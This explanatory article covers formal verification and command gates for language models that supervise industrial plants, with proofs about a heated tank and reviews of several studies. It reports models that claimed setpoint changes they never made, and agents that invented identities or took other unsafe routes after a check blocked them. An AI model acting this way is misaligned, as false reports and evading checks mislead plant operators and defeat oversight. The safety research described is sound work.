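# Formal verification of safety-critical tasks in industrial plants run with language models

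## Language models in plant operations and what a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system always meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to computer chips and railway signalling and, less consistently, to the programs that run chemical plants, power stations and factories. Companies and researchers are now testing large language models in these plants as advisers to operators, as agents that propose commands to the equipment, and as programmers of the controllers. A large language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text in reply to a request. What engineers can prove in advance about each use depends on which part of the job the proof covers, and they can often prove a good deal about a plant that uses a language model without proving anything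 about the model itself.

### The layers of an automated plant

The bottom layer is the equipment, which includes tanks, pumps, valves and heaters, the sensors that measure them, and the motors and switches that move them. The layer directly above is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats one short cycle for as long as the plant runs. In each cycle, called a scan, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program once and writes its outputs. A scan typically takes tens of milliseconds or less.

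Much of the controller's work is regulatory control, which keeps a measured quantity near a target (the setpoint) by making constant small corrections, as a thermostat does. The controller also runs interlocks, which are control logic that forbids an action while a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock can prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed.

The safety instrumented system is protective equipment, separate from the ordinary controls, with its own sensors and logic. It acts only when a measured quantity reaches a limit, and then brings the plant to a safe state, usually by shutting part of it down (a trip). Engineers use four safety integrity levels to grade how reliable each of its functions must be.

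Supervisory control works more slowly, over minutes and hours. It involves choosing setpoints, starting and stopping equipment, and moving the plant from one operating mode to another. Human operators do most of this work today, with help from optimisation software. Plants that use a language model usually use it for this work.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant that makes acetone in a heated reactor. The plant has eight regulatory loops, 22 alarms and eleven protective interlocks. Each equipment command passes through four stages: the regulatory controller's request, the supervisory adjustment, the protective system's override, and the equipment's physical response. A language model acts only at the supervisory stage. If the reactor reaches 348 kelvin (about 75 °C) or its contents fall too low, the protective system cuts the heating, and the model cannot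 change or bypass those thresholds. An equipment fault can still make correct protective logic produce the wrong result. For example, the protective system may order a gas vent fully open while a fault holds it at a fifth of its travel.

Experts disagree about how far down this stack language models should go. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries, numbers the layers from 0 (field devices) to 5 (business networks). It places language models typically at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the plant, and leaves the lower levels to simpler predictive models. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can make up plausible falsehoods.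 The guidance is voluntary, and researchers have since published experiments with language models at the supervisory level.

### Three roles for a language model

A language model used as an assistant reads plant documents and data and answers questions, but it cannot send commands. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) describe an assistant they built for the manufacturer GE Vernova. At two gas power plants, it traces a shutdown signal backwards through the control logic and explains which conditions could have produced it. A wrong answer can still lead to harm if someone believes it, and engineers cannot easily check the answers by eye because the logic of one of these plants contains about 97,000 function blocks.

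A *language-model operator* is a language model used as a supervisory agent, which reads plant data such as alarms and measurements and proposes commands to the control system. In the experiments in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), language models supervising a simulated chemical plant could change setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops and start pre-approved procedures, but could not move a valve.

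Such limits exist because language models may invent component names, propose infeasible actions or ignore what an actuator can do. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) points out these problems and concludes that the model should propose actions but never execute them. By contrast, in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model set the power of two heaters on a laboratory rig and held the temperature about as well as a conventional controller.

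Industry is moving in the same direction, though how far is less clear. After a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, Honeywell (2026) announced a control platform whose AI agents act for the operator in abnormal situations. The company does not say whether those agents are language models.

A language model that writes controller code does its work before the plant runs. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) used language models at the automation company ABB to turn written requirements into graphical control logic. Across 65 test cases, the system produced 98.6% of the correct connections without human help. That is an impressive saving of labour, but it is useless as a safety argument because one missing connection can disable an interlock. However, an engineer can study finished code for a week before loading it, whereas a supervisory agent generates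 each command only when the plant needs it.

### The heated tank

All the examples use the same small imaginary plant, a tank of water with a heater, a drain, a level sensor and a temperature sensor. A PLC switches the heater. Above the PLC, a supervisory program reads the sensors once a minute and sends the heater a command that a language-model operator has proposed.

The plant has two requirements. The heater must be off when the level is below 30% of a full tank, because the heating element would be exposed to air and would burn out if it were on. The temperature must never exceed 90 °C.

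| What the tank can do | Bound |
|---|---|
| Fall in level through the drain | at most 5% of a full tank per minute |
| Rise in temperature with the heater on | at most 2 °C per minute |
| Further rise from stored heat after the heater cuts off | at most 3 °C in all |
| Error of the temperature sensor | at most 1 °C either way |
| Time between supervisory checks | 1 minute |
| Time for the heater to respond to a command | at most 30 seconds |

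### Properties and models

A run is one complete history of a system. For the tank, it consists of the level, the temperature, the command and the state of the heater at every moment from the start onwards. A property is a precise statement about behaviour that is either true or false of every run. "The heater is never on with the level below 30%" is a property, but "The operator handles the tank sensibly" is too vague to be one. Formally, a run is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and a property P is a set of runs. A system satisfies P if every run it can produce belongs to P, so a single run outside P is enough to show that the system does not satisfy it.

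Properties come in two basic kinds. P is a *safety property* if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch s₀ … sₙ after which no continuation can satisfy P. For example, if the heater is on at 14:07 with the level at 28%, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. P is a *liveness property* if it requires something to happen eventually, so that every finite stretch has some continuation that satisfies P. "After a request for hot water, the tank eventually reaches 60 °C" is a liveness property, because even after ten cold hours the tank might still heat up. Adding the deadline "within 40 minutes" makes it a safety property, because any failure can be detected by minute 41.

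Both tank requirements are safety properties. If the water starts cool and nothing else warms it, a heater that never switches on satisfies both. A specification, the set of formal properties used to check a system, therefore needs to cover what the plant must do as well as what it must avoid.

The plant model is the mathematical description of the equipment and process that a proof assumes. For the tank, it is little more than the table above, which gives limits rather than exact values. For example, the drain may run at any rate up to 5% a minute, and the rate may change at any time. The model therefore allows infinitely many possible runs instead of predicting a specific one, and a proof has to hold for all of them.

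Proofs usually cover infinitely many runs by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. If both parts are true, the condition holds after any number of steps. A proof is a chain of statements, each of which follows logically from the plant model, the program or earlier statements.

### A proof by hand

In this example, the heater must never be on when the level is below 30%. At each check, the supervisory program sends "off" if the level is below 37.5% and otherwise passes on whatever the language-model operator proposes. The assumptions are that the level reading is exact, each command stands until the next check, the heater carries out each command within 30 seconds, and the heater is off with no command pending when the first check begins.

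The obvious candidate for an invariant is the requirement itself: "the heater is off or the level is at least 30%". It does not work. Suppose that at some check the heater is on and the level is exactly 30%. The condition holds and the program sends "off", but the heater may take 30 seconds to obey, and in that time the drain can remove another 2.5%. The heater is then on at a level below 30%. The program never actually gets into that position, but the candidate condition is too weak to rule it out. A slightly stronger one succeeds:

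*At every check, the heater is off or the level is at least 32.5%.*

It holds at the first check because the heater is off. We then assume it holds at some check and follow the tank through the next minute.

If the level at the check is 37.5% or more, the drain can remove at most 5% in the minute before the next check, so the level stays at or above 32.5% whatever command the language model proposed. The requirement therefore holds throughout that minute, and the invariant holds at the next check.

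If the level is below 37.5%, the program sends "off". If the heater is already off, it stays off, since any earlier "on" command took effect well before this check. If the heater is on, the invariant guarantees that the level is at least 32.5%. The heater switches off within 30 seconds, during which the level falls by at most 2.5%, so the level is still at least 30% when it stops heating. The heater is then off at the next check, and the invariant holds again.

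Those are the only two cases, so the requirement holds in every minute of every run. ∎

The threshold is 37.5%, which is the required 30% plus the 5 points the level can fall between checks and the 2.5 points it can fall while the heater switches off. A threshold of 36% would be too low. With the heater on, a reading of exactly 36% could let an "on" command through. A fully open drain would bring the level to 31% by the next check, and a slow heater would still be on at 28.5%, below the required 30%.

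The proof does not depend on how the language model chooses its proposals, so it holds whether the model is well trained, confused or under an attacker's control. It also does not show that the proposals are any good, and it would still hold if the model left the water cold all day.

### What a verification result claims

Every verification result has the form *this system, under this model, satisfies this property*. For the tank, the system is the supervisory rule and the heater it commands, the model is the table and the listed assumptions, and the property is the one about the 30% level. If a cracked pipe empties the tank at 8% a minute, the level can drop from 37.5% to 29.5% between two checks with the heater on. The theorem is still true of the model, but the model no longer matches the tank. The result also holds for the real plant only if the computer that runs the rule, the level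 sensor and any software that checked the proof work correctly. Everything a proof relies on in this way is part of its trusted base.

Suppose the engineer who wrote "30%" misread a drawing, and the top of the heating element is actually at 35%. Verification compares the system with its specification, so the proof above still succeeds. Validation checks whether the specification and the plant model are right for this plant, and someone who compares the drawing with the tank will find the mistake. Testing runs the actual equipment. Ten trial drainings might reveal a scorched element, which a proof based on the wrong number could not, but they would cover only ten runs. Simulation runs the plant model on a computer, perhaps a million times, but it would use the wrong 30% and any other errors in the model. It could also miss the faulty 36% threshold, which fails only when a reading falls between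 36% and 37.5%, the drain then runs at more than 4% a minute, and the heater is slow to respond.

Alhazmi's experiments show that gap in a far larger plant. Before a proposed setpoint change or switch of control loops took effect, a plant simulator tested it six hours ahead. The simulation started from the plant's exact state and included the disturbances under way, so its forecast was better than any real control room could have. Every action that took effect had passed this check, but 3 of the 156 runs supervised by language models still ended in a trip. In one of them, Alhazmi reports, the model GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that the plant would have absorbed unaided. It made five moves in under six hours, and the stripper, a downstream vessel, drained to its low-level interlock at hour 16.5.

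The check evaluated each action alone, but the trouble built up across several actions and over 10 to 22 hours. It also set no minimum margin for the vessel levels, and tested only whether the simulated plant would trip, or trip sooner, within six hours. The tank's proof works because every permitted step preserves such a margin, 32.5%. Vyas and Mercangöz state that their simulation check gives no formal guarantee beyond its 30-minute horizon.

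## Which subtasks can carry a proof

The tank's proof covers one small part of an operator's job, deciding whether to let a heater command through. It doesn't cover noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause or choosing a remedy. To find out how much of this work a proof could also cover, engineers have to divide the job into subtasks.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) splits the response to a fault into monitoring, planning, choosing actions, simulating them, validating them and revising the rejected ones. Language models do the planning and choose the actions. Ordinary software monitors the sensors, runs the simulation and decides whether a plan may go ahead. The paper assumes that the monitoring software supplies the fault's location, so the language models do not have to find it.

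Vyas and colleagues tested two models on a simulated mixing plant with four tanks. GPT-4.1-mini completed all 60 runs, while the older GPT-4o-mini completed 51. In five of its nine failures, a pump had degraded, and the model tended to switch on the main pump as well as the equipment it needed. In the other four, a sensor was faulty, and the model tended to send liquid through a bypass although the normal path still worked. A fixed list of permitted pumps for each recovery path would prevent the extra activation, and Vyas and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction. The needless bypass is harder to prevent because a check would have to establish whether the normal path works.

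### Five tests

A requirement has to be *observable*, meaning that engineers can write it in terms of quantities the system records, such as sensor readings, commands and clock times. "The heater command is off whenever the level reading is below 37.5%" is observable, but "The summary mentions everything important" is not, because no instrument measures importance. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes the same distinction for software agents that send email and move money. A program can enforce a daily cap on payments by adding them up, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal information, because that depends on what the email means. The best available guarantee in that case is an error rate.

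The subtask must also be *tractable*, meaning that it has few enough states to explore or that a manageable model describes them. If the tank's level came in whole percentages, the level, the heater and the last command would have 101 × 2 × 2 = 404 combinations, which a computer can check instantly. Forty on-off valves have about a trillion. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this growth, known as state-space explosion, as the obstacle to model checking (the automatic exploration of all of a model's behaviours) on tasks of realistic size. A subtask with infinitely many states can still be tractable, since two inequalities were enough for the tank's continuous level. But Ray shows that if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can decide for every rule even whether it is trivial. Caps that only count upwards avoid this problem.

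A check is *timely* if it can recognise a violation before the effect becomes irreversible. A program that searched yesterday's log for moments with the heater on below 30% would be accurate but too late, because the element would already have burnt out. Liveness properties never allow a timely check. Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", where nobody can take the payment back once it has gone through.

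A check that refuses a command needs a *safe default*. For the tank, that is "heater off". Ray treats a blocked action as having no outside effect, which makes refusal safe by definition, though he notes that this leaves out delays and retries. But if a reactor produces its own heat and its cooling fails, refusing every command lets it overheat. Vyas and colleagues therefore hand control to a separate safety system when no acceptable plan is found in time. In its guidance, CISA asks for a failsafe that returns the process to traditional automation or manual control. Manual control can serve as a default only while staff can still run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that reliance on AI erodes that skill.

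Finally, the subtask needs a *simple checker* that is deterministic and small. A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict for the same input, so a proof about it also covers its future verdicts. It should be small because it belongs to the trusted base and somebody has to verify it. The tank's checker makes one comparison. A second language model does not qualify as a simple checker. Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, point out that a reviewing agent built on the same model as the designing agent is not truly independent. They treat the reviewing agent's opinion as evidence for a human reviewer.

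### The tests applied

A subtask can pass with one requirement and fail with another, so each row of the table names the requirement it uses. "Depends" means the answer varies by plant or by tool.

| Subtask and requirement | Observable | Tractable | Timely | Safe default | Simple checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alarms and logs: the summary omits nothing important | no | no | yes | yes | no |
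| Diagnosing a fault: the named cause is the real one | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Retrieving a procedure: the text is the current approved version | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Proposing an action: the action suits the situation | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Formatting the command: it names a real device and an allowed value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Authorising the command: the present readings permit it | yes | yes | yes | depends | yes |
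| Ordering several actions: no step starts before its conditions hold | yes | depends | yes | depends | yes |
| Changing a setpoint: every limit still holds afterwards | yes | depends | depends | depends | depends |
| Writing controller code: the program satisfies a stated property | yes | depends | yes | yes | depends |
| Shutting down: the shutdown starts whenever a reading reaches its limit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

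In reading, diagnosing and proposing, a wrong answer on a screen changes nothing until a person or a program acts on it, and the operator can always go back to the raw alarm list. But these subtasks have no requirement that a program could check. Retrieving a procedure can carry a proof only because its requirement is modest. A program can compare the revision number with the register of approved documents, but deciding whether the procedure is right for the current fault is diagnosis.

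When a subtask involves ordering steps, it is uncertain what the system should do by default, because stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting, for instance when a vessel is half purged of flammable gas. A setpoint change affects the plant only through the plant's physics, so a proof needs a model of that physics. The tank's physics fits in six lines, whereas Alhazmi's simulated plant has 50 state variables, coupled by material that flows back to earlier stages. Controller code has an advantage in timing because engineers can check it before they load it, and can keep the old program if the new code fails the check. The tools that check it are deterministic but often large.

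Shutting down can carry a proof when a sensor reading triggers it. The language models in Alhazmi's experiments could also decide to shut down before any limit was reached, and that decision is a proposal like any other the model makes.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that use tools to read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations. If plants are similar, the subtasks with the best trial records are mostly ones that cannot carry a proof.

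### A diagnosis and a verified reading

Suppose the tank's temperature reading climbs from 70 to 76 °C although the supervisory program has been sending "off". The heater's switch may have stuck on, or the sensor may have drifted while the water stayed at 70 °C. For the subtask "Diagnose the cause of the rising temperature", the language-model operator must say which happened, but the tank's two sensors may give identical readings in both cases.

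That settles whether a proof is possible. Call the two runs r and r′. They have different causes but the same readings. Any diagnosis that a program computes from the readings must be the same for r and r′, so it is wrong for at least one of them. ∎

The argument applies to every program, however capable. A current meter on the heater would distinguish these two causes, but the meter can fail too, and a real plant has many more possible faults than instruments. A maintenance note saying someone replaced the sensor yesterday might make one cause more likely without proving it.

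Researchers can still measure how often diagnoses are right. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, data from 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant with six possible answers. The models averaged 65% correct. When they also saw the answer of a conventional statistical classifier, they averaged 77%, but the classifier alone scored 83%, so they would have done better by copying it. In 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier could have corrected a model, the final answer was still wrong. Kim chose a classifier that made enough errors to study disagreement, so 83% is not the best that conventional tools can do.

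The rule "Never act on a diagnosis without a verified sensor reading" can carry a proof once "verified" is defined. For example, the tank could have a second thermometer, also accurate to within 1 °C. A reading would then be verified if both thermometers took it at the same moment, less than ten seconds ago, and the two values differ by at most 2 °C. The limit is 2 °C because two working thermometers in the same water cannot differ by more than that.

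The rule must cover every "on" command, because no program can reliably tell whether a command is based on a diagnosis. It must also exempt "off", because otherwise a broken thermometer could keep the heater running. The revised rule is that *the supervisory program sends "on" only if it holds a verified reading, and otherwise sends "off"*. This rule passes all five tests because the program records the readings, times and commands, distinguishes only a few cases, decides before it sends anything, has "off" as its default and needs only a few comparisons.

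The rule does not make the diagnosis any more likely to be right. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a method for evaluating industrial advice, separates the diagnosis from the proposed action. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend an action that relies on a suspect flow meter, or it may fail to find the cause and properly ask for a check. The method grades the proposed action on its evidence, its grasp of the hazard, its authority, its procedure and its physical consequences, and a good score on one cannot make up for failure on another. Verifying, holding and escalating to a person all count as proper actions. Fixed code applies the rules, but engineers write the plant profile that contains them, and an error in the profile will produce the same wrong verdict every time.

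### How two deployed systems divide the work

Fu and Gabriel's power-plant assistant divides diagnosis similarly. Fixed code finds the conditions that could have produced a shutdown signal, because the control logic spells them out, but identifying which one did takes measurements and an engineer's judgement. When Fu and Gabriel replayed a shutdown from October 2025, the assistant traced the signal to logic that compares a valve's commanded and actual positions. A separate analysis of the plant's records then showed that the command had fallen from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97.

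The fixed code converts a file exported by the plant's engineering software into a graph of blocks and signals, which the system rebuilds whenever the control logic changes. At one site the graph has 221,406 nodes. When a user asks a question, phrase-matching rules try to assign it to one of eight types, such as "what drives this signal?". If they fail, the language model picks a type or declines the question. Fixed code then looks up the names in the question and prompts the user when one is ambiguous, since a single short block name can occur in more than 150 places. It searches the graph within set limits and records whether those limits cut the search short. The language model explains the result in prose but cannot alter the graph on the screen.

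Two earlier prototypes gave the models more to do. In one, a model that reads images reconstructed the logic from 6,979 printed pages, but only about half of the connections it reported were real. In the other, a language model planned its own searches. On 40 generated questions, each asked three times, its answers scored 85% for correctness, compared with 94% for fixed searches. This gap is only a rough indication, because another language model graded the answers and all the questions concerned the surroundings of one alarm. The difference in consistency is more telling, as the fixed searches retrieved identical parts of the graph each time, while the results of the model's own searches had an average overlap of 0.61, where 1 means identical.

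Fu and Gabriel's rule is to "enumerate before delegating", which means that if developers can list the valid operations in advance, the model should only choose among them. They report no formal proof, but the search meets the five tests. An engineer could prove, for example, that every connection on the screen exists in the exported file. No such proof is available for the model's choice of question type or for its prose.

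IBM's maintenance system, Condition Insight, compares a language model's judgement of each machine with one computed from explicit rules. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the system on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites. Fixed code condenses meter readings, repair records and known failure modes into evidence. The model uses this evidence to assign each machine a category, such as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and to write an explanation and recommendations. In parallel, the rules derive the category from signs such as overdue repairs and abnormal readings. The system only gives advice and triggers no action.

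The model's category matched the rules' category about 70% of the time with a plain prompt and about 90% of the time with a prompt that stated the rules' criteria. A match shows that the model followed the rules, but it is little evidence of whether the machine is healthy. Because the model still departed from the rules in about one case in ten when the prompt included their criteria, fixed code is clearly the better choice for assigning the category. There is no similar rule for checking the explanation, and O'Donncha and colleagues use other language models to judge whether its statements are supported.

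### The unproved remainder

In all these designs, the part that could be formally verified is smaller than the task people care about. One objection is that narrowing a task until it can be verified just moves the danger into the unverified part.

A program or action can pass its checks and the task can still fail. *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark that runs model-written controller programs in simulated plants, includes a program that passed checks against automatically generated properties but could never finish its job. The program and the properties were based on the same misreading of a sensor's feedback. In Alhazmi's experiments, every executed action had passed its checks, and the remaining failures included needless interventions, misdiagnoses and correct diagnoses that the model later abandoned. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that most existing systems verify single actions, and that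 none reliably verifies the safety of whole tasks at scale. It also describes agents that invented user identities to get past a check, or found another unsafe route after a check blocked the first.

Whether a proof removes a danger or only moves it to the unproved part depends on what the proved property rules out. If no run that satisfies the property includes a particular harm, that harm cannot occur, whatever the unproved part does. This is how the tank's 37.5% rule keeps the heating element from being exposed, as long as the plant model is accurate.

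If P and H overlap, the proof narrows the model's options but still allows harm. The verified-reading rule has this weakness, because when both thermometers read 89 °C, an "on" command satisfies the rule and the water can still pass 90 °C. Proving that a command is well formed is weaker still, since a well-formed command can be disastrous. Engineers therefore do better to start from the harm and work back to something observable than to start from whatever is easy to check.

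The objection still holds for harms that nobody has listed, since engineers have to describe H before they can exclude it. It also applies to control room staff. The CISA guidance warns that operators who depend on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it. A proved gate could make this worse if staff assume that "verified" also covers the model's advice.

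## Checking each command before it reaches the plant

A proof constrains a language-model operator most directly in the subtask of authorising commands. A gate is a program that performs this subtask by allowing, blocking or replacing each proposed command before it takes effect. The tank's supervisory program is a gate because it replaces any "on" command with "off" when the level is below 37.5%.

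A gate is a function g(h, a), where h is the list of commands that have taken effect so far and a is the newly proposed command. It may also use the plant's sensor readings. Its output is "allow", "block" or a substitute command. A gate is *sound* for a property P if the commands that take effect never violate P, whatever anyone proposes. It is *transparent* for P if it leaves unchanged every series of proposed commands that would satisfy P without it. A useful gate must be both sound and transparent, since a gate can be sound just by blocking every command, or transparent just by allowing every command.

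Soundness covers every series of proposals, including those from a language model that responds to each refusal by trying something else. Transparency depends on how engineers word the property. When the level is steady at 35% and the drain is shut, heating would be harmless, but the tank's gate still sends "off". The gate is therefore not transparent for the original requirement about the 30% level, though it is for the stricter rule "never send 'on' when the level reading is below 37.5%".

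### What a gate can enforce

Ray proves exactly which properties have a gate that is both sound and transparent. The theorem assumes that at least one run satisfies P. It also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the level reading at least 37.5%?", rather than estimates from a fallible judge. The gate's memory is limited to a fixed number of internal modes, a fixed number of stored values, and counters. A finite list of commands is a permitted history if it does not yet violate P. A sound and transparent gate with this kind of memory exists if and only if P is a safety property and a machine with the same kind of memory can recognise the permitted histories.

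The proof of the "if" half uses a gate that runs the recognising machine alongside the plant and blocks any command that would take the history outside the permitted set. The gate is sound because a blocked command adds nothing to the history, so only permitted histories occur. It is transparent because a series of proposals that satisfies P stays within the permitted set, so the gate blocks none of them.

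For the "only if" half, suppose someone has a sound and transparent gate for a property that is not a safety property. Then there is a run x that violates P although every finite opening stretch of x could still continue into a run that satisfies P. Propose the commands of x one at a time. At each step, the gate has seen only what it would also see in some satisfying run, and transparency forces it to allow the next command. It therefore lets through the whole of x, which violates P, so it was not sound after all. The gate also supplies the recogniser: feed it a history, and reject the history as soon as the gate would change something. ∎

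The tank rule "every opened drain is eventually closed" illustrates the problem. A model that proposes "open" and later "close" obeys the rule, so a transparent gate must allow its "open". A model that proposes "open" and never proposes another command for the drain looks the same when the gate has to decide. The gate therefore allows that "open" too, the water runs out, and there is no later command to block. Ray shows that choosing at random or substituting other commands does not help the gate here.

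Some monitors can hold an action back and release it later. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described these monitors, called edit automata, in 2005. They can enforce rules such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. This doesn't help with a drain, because the monitor would hold "open" until "close" arrived and then release both together, so no water would leave the tank.

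Adding a deadline, as in "every opened drain closes within ten minutes", turns the rule into a safety property, but the gate still can't enforce it by blocking commands. Ray's theorem assumes that every event is a proposal the gate can block, and here the violation comes from the passing of time. The gate must either be able to send "close" itself or accept only drain commands that state a duration, with a timer in the PLC to shut the valve.

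### Analysing the rules in advance

Engineers also want to check a rule before they install it. The most basic check is whether the rule can ever block anything, since a mistyped condition might make it useless. Ray's result about two counters limits this kind of analysis. It rests on a classic construction called a Minsky machine, in which two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero are enough to imitate any computer program. A rule can be written to forbid the step at which the imitated program would halt. That rule can block something if and only if the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. So no tool can check all such rules in advance, although a gate could still enforce one by following it one step at a time.

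Caps are easier because their counters never come down. For "at most 20 heater starts a day", every count above 20 has the same consequences, so an analysis needs only 22 cases, one for each count from 0 to 20 and one for anything higher. If each of a thousand heaters has its own cap, analysing one heater is enough, since no heater's count affects another's. Revocation, as in "no further commands after the operator withdraws permission", needs only a yes-or-no flag. Ray proves that a computer can analyse any combination of such rules using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, though it may take a very long time. This result requires the rules to compare each counter with a constant, because comparing counters with each other makes the problem undecidable again.

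A real PLC's counters are finite, so every rule about them is decidable in principle. But two 16-bit counters have about 4.3 billion combinations of values, so it is still better to write rules as caps and flags where possible.

### From execution monitors to rules for agents

The theory began in computer security. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor which watches a program and stops it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. Stopping a program usually does little harm, but a plant's physical processes continue after its commands stop. A monitor that waits until the next command would itself break the rule may therefore act too late.

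Shields deal with this by including a model of the surroundings. Roderick Bloem and others introduced them in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and others applied them in 2018 to controllers that learn by trial and error. The designers compute a set of states in which the property holds. From each state in the set, at least one command must keep the system in the set, whatever the surroundings do. The shield then allows only such commands. The tank's first invariant, "the heater is off or the level is at least 32.5%", describes such a set. From any state in it, sending "off" keeps the tank in the set even with the drain fully open.

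Most gates for language-model agents are sets of short rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For the tank, the trigger would be "before a heater command", the check "level below 37.5%" and the enforcement "send 'off' instead". Other enforcements stop the agent, ask the user, or have a language model reconsider the action, though the last carries no guarantee. In tests, the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, with delays of milliseconds. But even a gate that enforces its rules perfectly can't stop a hazard that no rule covers, and when OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules for the robots, they caught only 71% of the hazards.

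### A gate for the tank's drain

The 37.5% rule protects the heating element by cutting the heater. Suppose the engineers would rather keep the water heating and restrict the drain instead. They replace the rule with a gate on both devices. The language-model operator can now propose "drain for d minutes", and a PLC timer shuts the valve when the time is up. With the heater on, the level at L per cent and no drain already running, the gate allows the command if

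L − 5d ≥ 30,

because the drain removes at most 5% a minute. At a level of 65%, a 6-minute drain leaves at least 35%, and the gate allows it. An 8-minute drain could leave only 25%, and the gate refuses. The longest drain it would allow is 7 minutes.

This formula is not enough by itself because it ignores any drain already running. Suppose the 6-minute drain has been running for one minute, the level is 60%, and the model issues a command to drain for six more minutes. The formula gives 60 − 30 = 30, so the gate would allow the command. But five minutes of the earlier drain remain, and 11 minutes of draining could lower the level to 5%. The gate therefore has to store r, the minutes left on the timer, and test whether L − 5(r + d) ≥ 30. Storing r requires the kind of limited memory that appears in the theorem.

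The gate must check heater commands too, since a long drain that is harmless with the heater off becomes dangerous if the heater comes on halfway through. It allows "on" only if L − 5r ≥ 30. It also treats the heater as on until 30 seconds after an "off" command, because the heater may take that long to obey. The invariant is then:

*At every moment, the heater counts as off or L − 5r is at least 30.*

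It holds at the start, with the heater off. While water drains, each minute lowers L by at most 5 and r by exactly 1, so L − 5r cannot fall. The gate allows a new drain or an "on" command only if the invariant still holds afterwards. And since r is never negative, the level is at least 30% whenever the heater is on. ∎

The proof assumes an exact level reading, a valve that shuts on time, and a drain that nobody can open except through the gate.

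### The write path of a dry-room plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, put a gate between language models and real equipment. Their plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air to a test chamber, as some factories need for their dry rooms. The models can change its setpoints by only one route, and fixed code on that route handles every command in the same order:

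1. It checks that the command names a setpoint on the list for the current run.
2. It checks that the new value lies in the permitted range.
3. It checks whether a person has changed anything on the plant recently.
4. It applies the limits that the plant's software sets for all automated changes: absolute bounds, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits on change, and a waiting time between changes.
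5. It writes the value to the plant and reads it back.
6. It records the command, whether accepted or refused.

In 14 live runs, the models had to raise either the temperature of the chamber or the humidity of the air leaving it, and in each run they could change only one specific setpoint. For the temperature task this was the supply-air setpoint, which had to stay between 15 and 21 °C and could change by no more than 3 °C in total. Joo and Kim told the models the goal but not which setpoint they could use, so the models learned the limits from refusals. The gate refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for a setpoint the models were not allowed to change, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was for too large a step. The models still reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs.

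These runs tested only part of the gate and did not prove anything about it. The range check, the hourly limit and the waiting time never refused a proposal. Nobody changed a setting by hand during the runs, so the check for recent human changes had no changes to detect. A proof looks well within reach, because every check compares recorded values with fixed limits. It could show that no series of proposals moves the supply-air setpoint outside 15 to 21 °C. It would not show that the chamber stays within its own limits, because that depends on the physics of the air, which the checks leave out.

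The gate's log was also useful because it is the only trustworthy record of what a language model running the plant did. In at least four runs, the models reported setpoint changes that they had never made. In one of these runs, a model issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, giving supposed read-back values for four of them.

Gates are harder to build when the agent submits a whole program instead of a single value. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.8 write scripts for a physics experiment that traps single ions. Their gate runs each script in a simulator and compares every hardware operation with preset bounds. The simulated light detector always reports a count of zero, so the simulation follows only one branch of any script that reacts to a measurement. The number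 of branches can double with each measurement, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. The gate therefore rejects scripts when it recognises such a branch, but a script can disguise one. Wang and colleagues tested the gate thoroughly, attacking it with 1,932 scripts to find where its protection ends, but these tests do not prove that the gate is safe.

### Proving the gate's code

The tank's invariant is about a formula, but the plant runs a program that is supposed to compute it. Suppose the program stores the level in tenths of a per cent as a 16-bit unsigned integer, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. With no drain running, it computes the level minus 50 × d and allows the drain if the result is at least 300. At 65%, the result is 350 for a 6-minute drain and 250 for an 8-minute one, so the program correctly allows the first and refuses the second. For a 14-minute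 drain, the result should be −50, but the integer wraps round to 65,486 and the gate allows a drain that could empty the tank.

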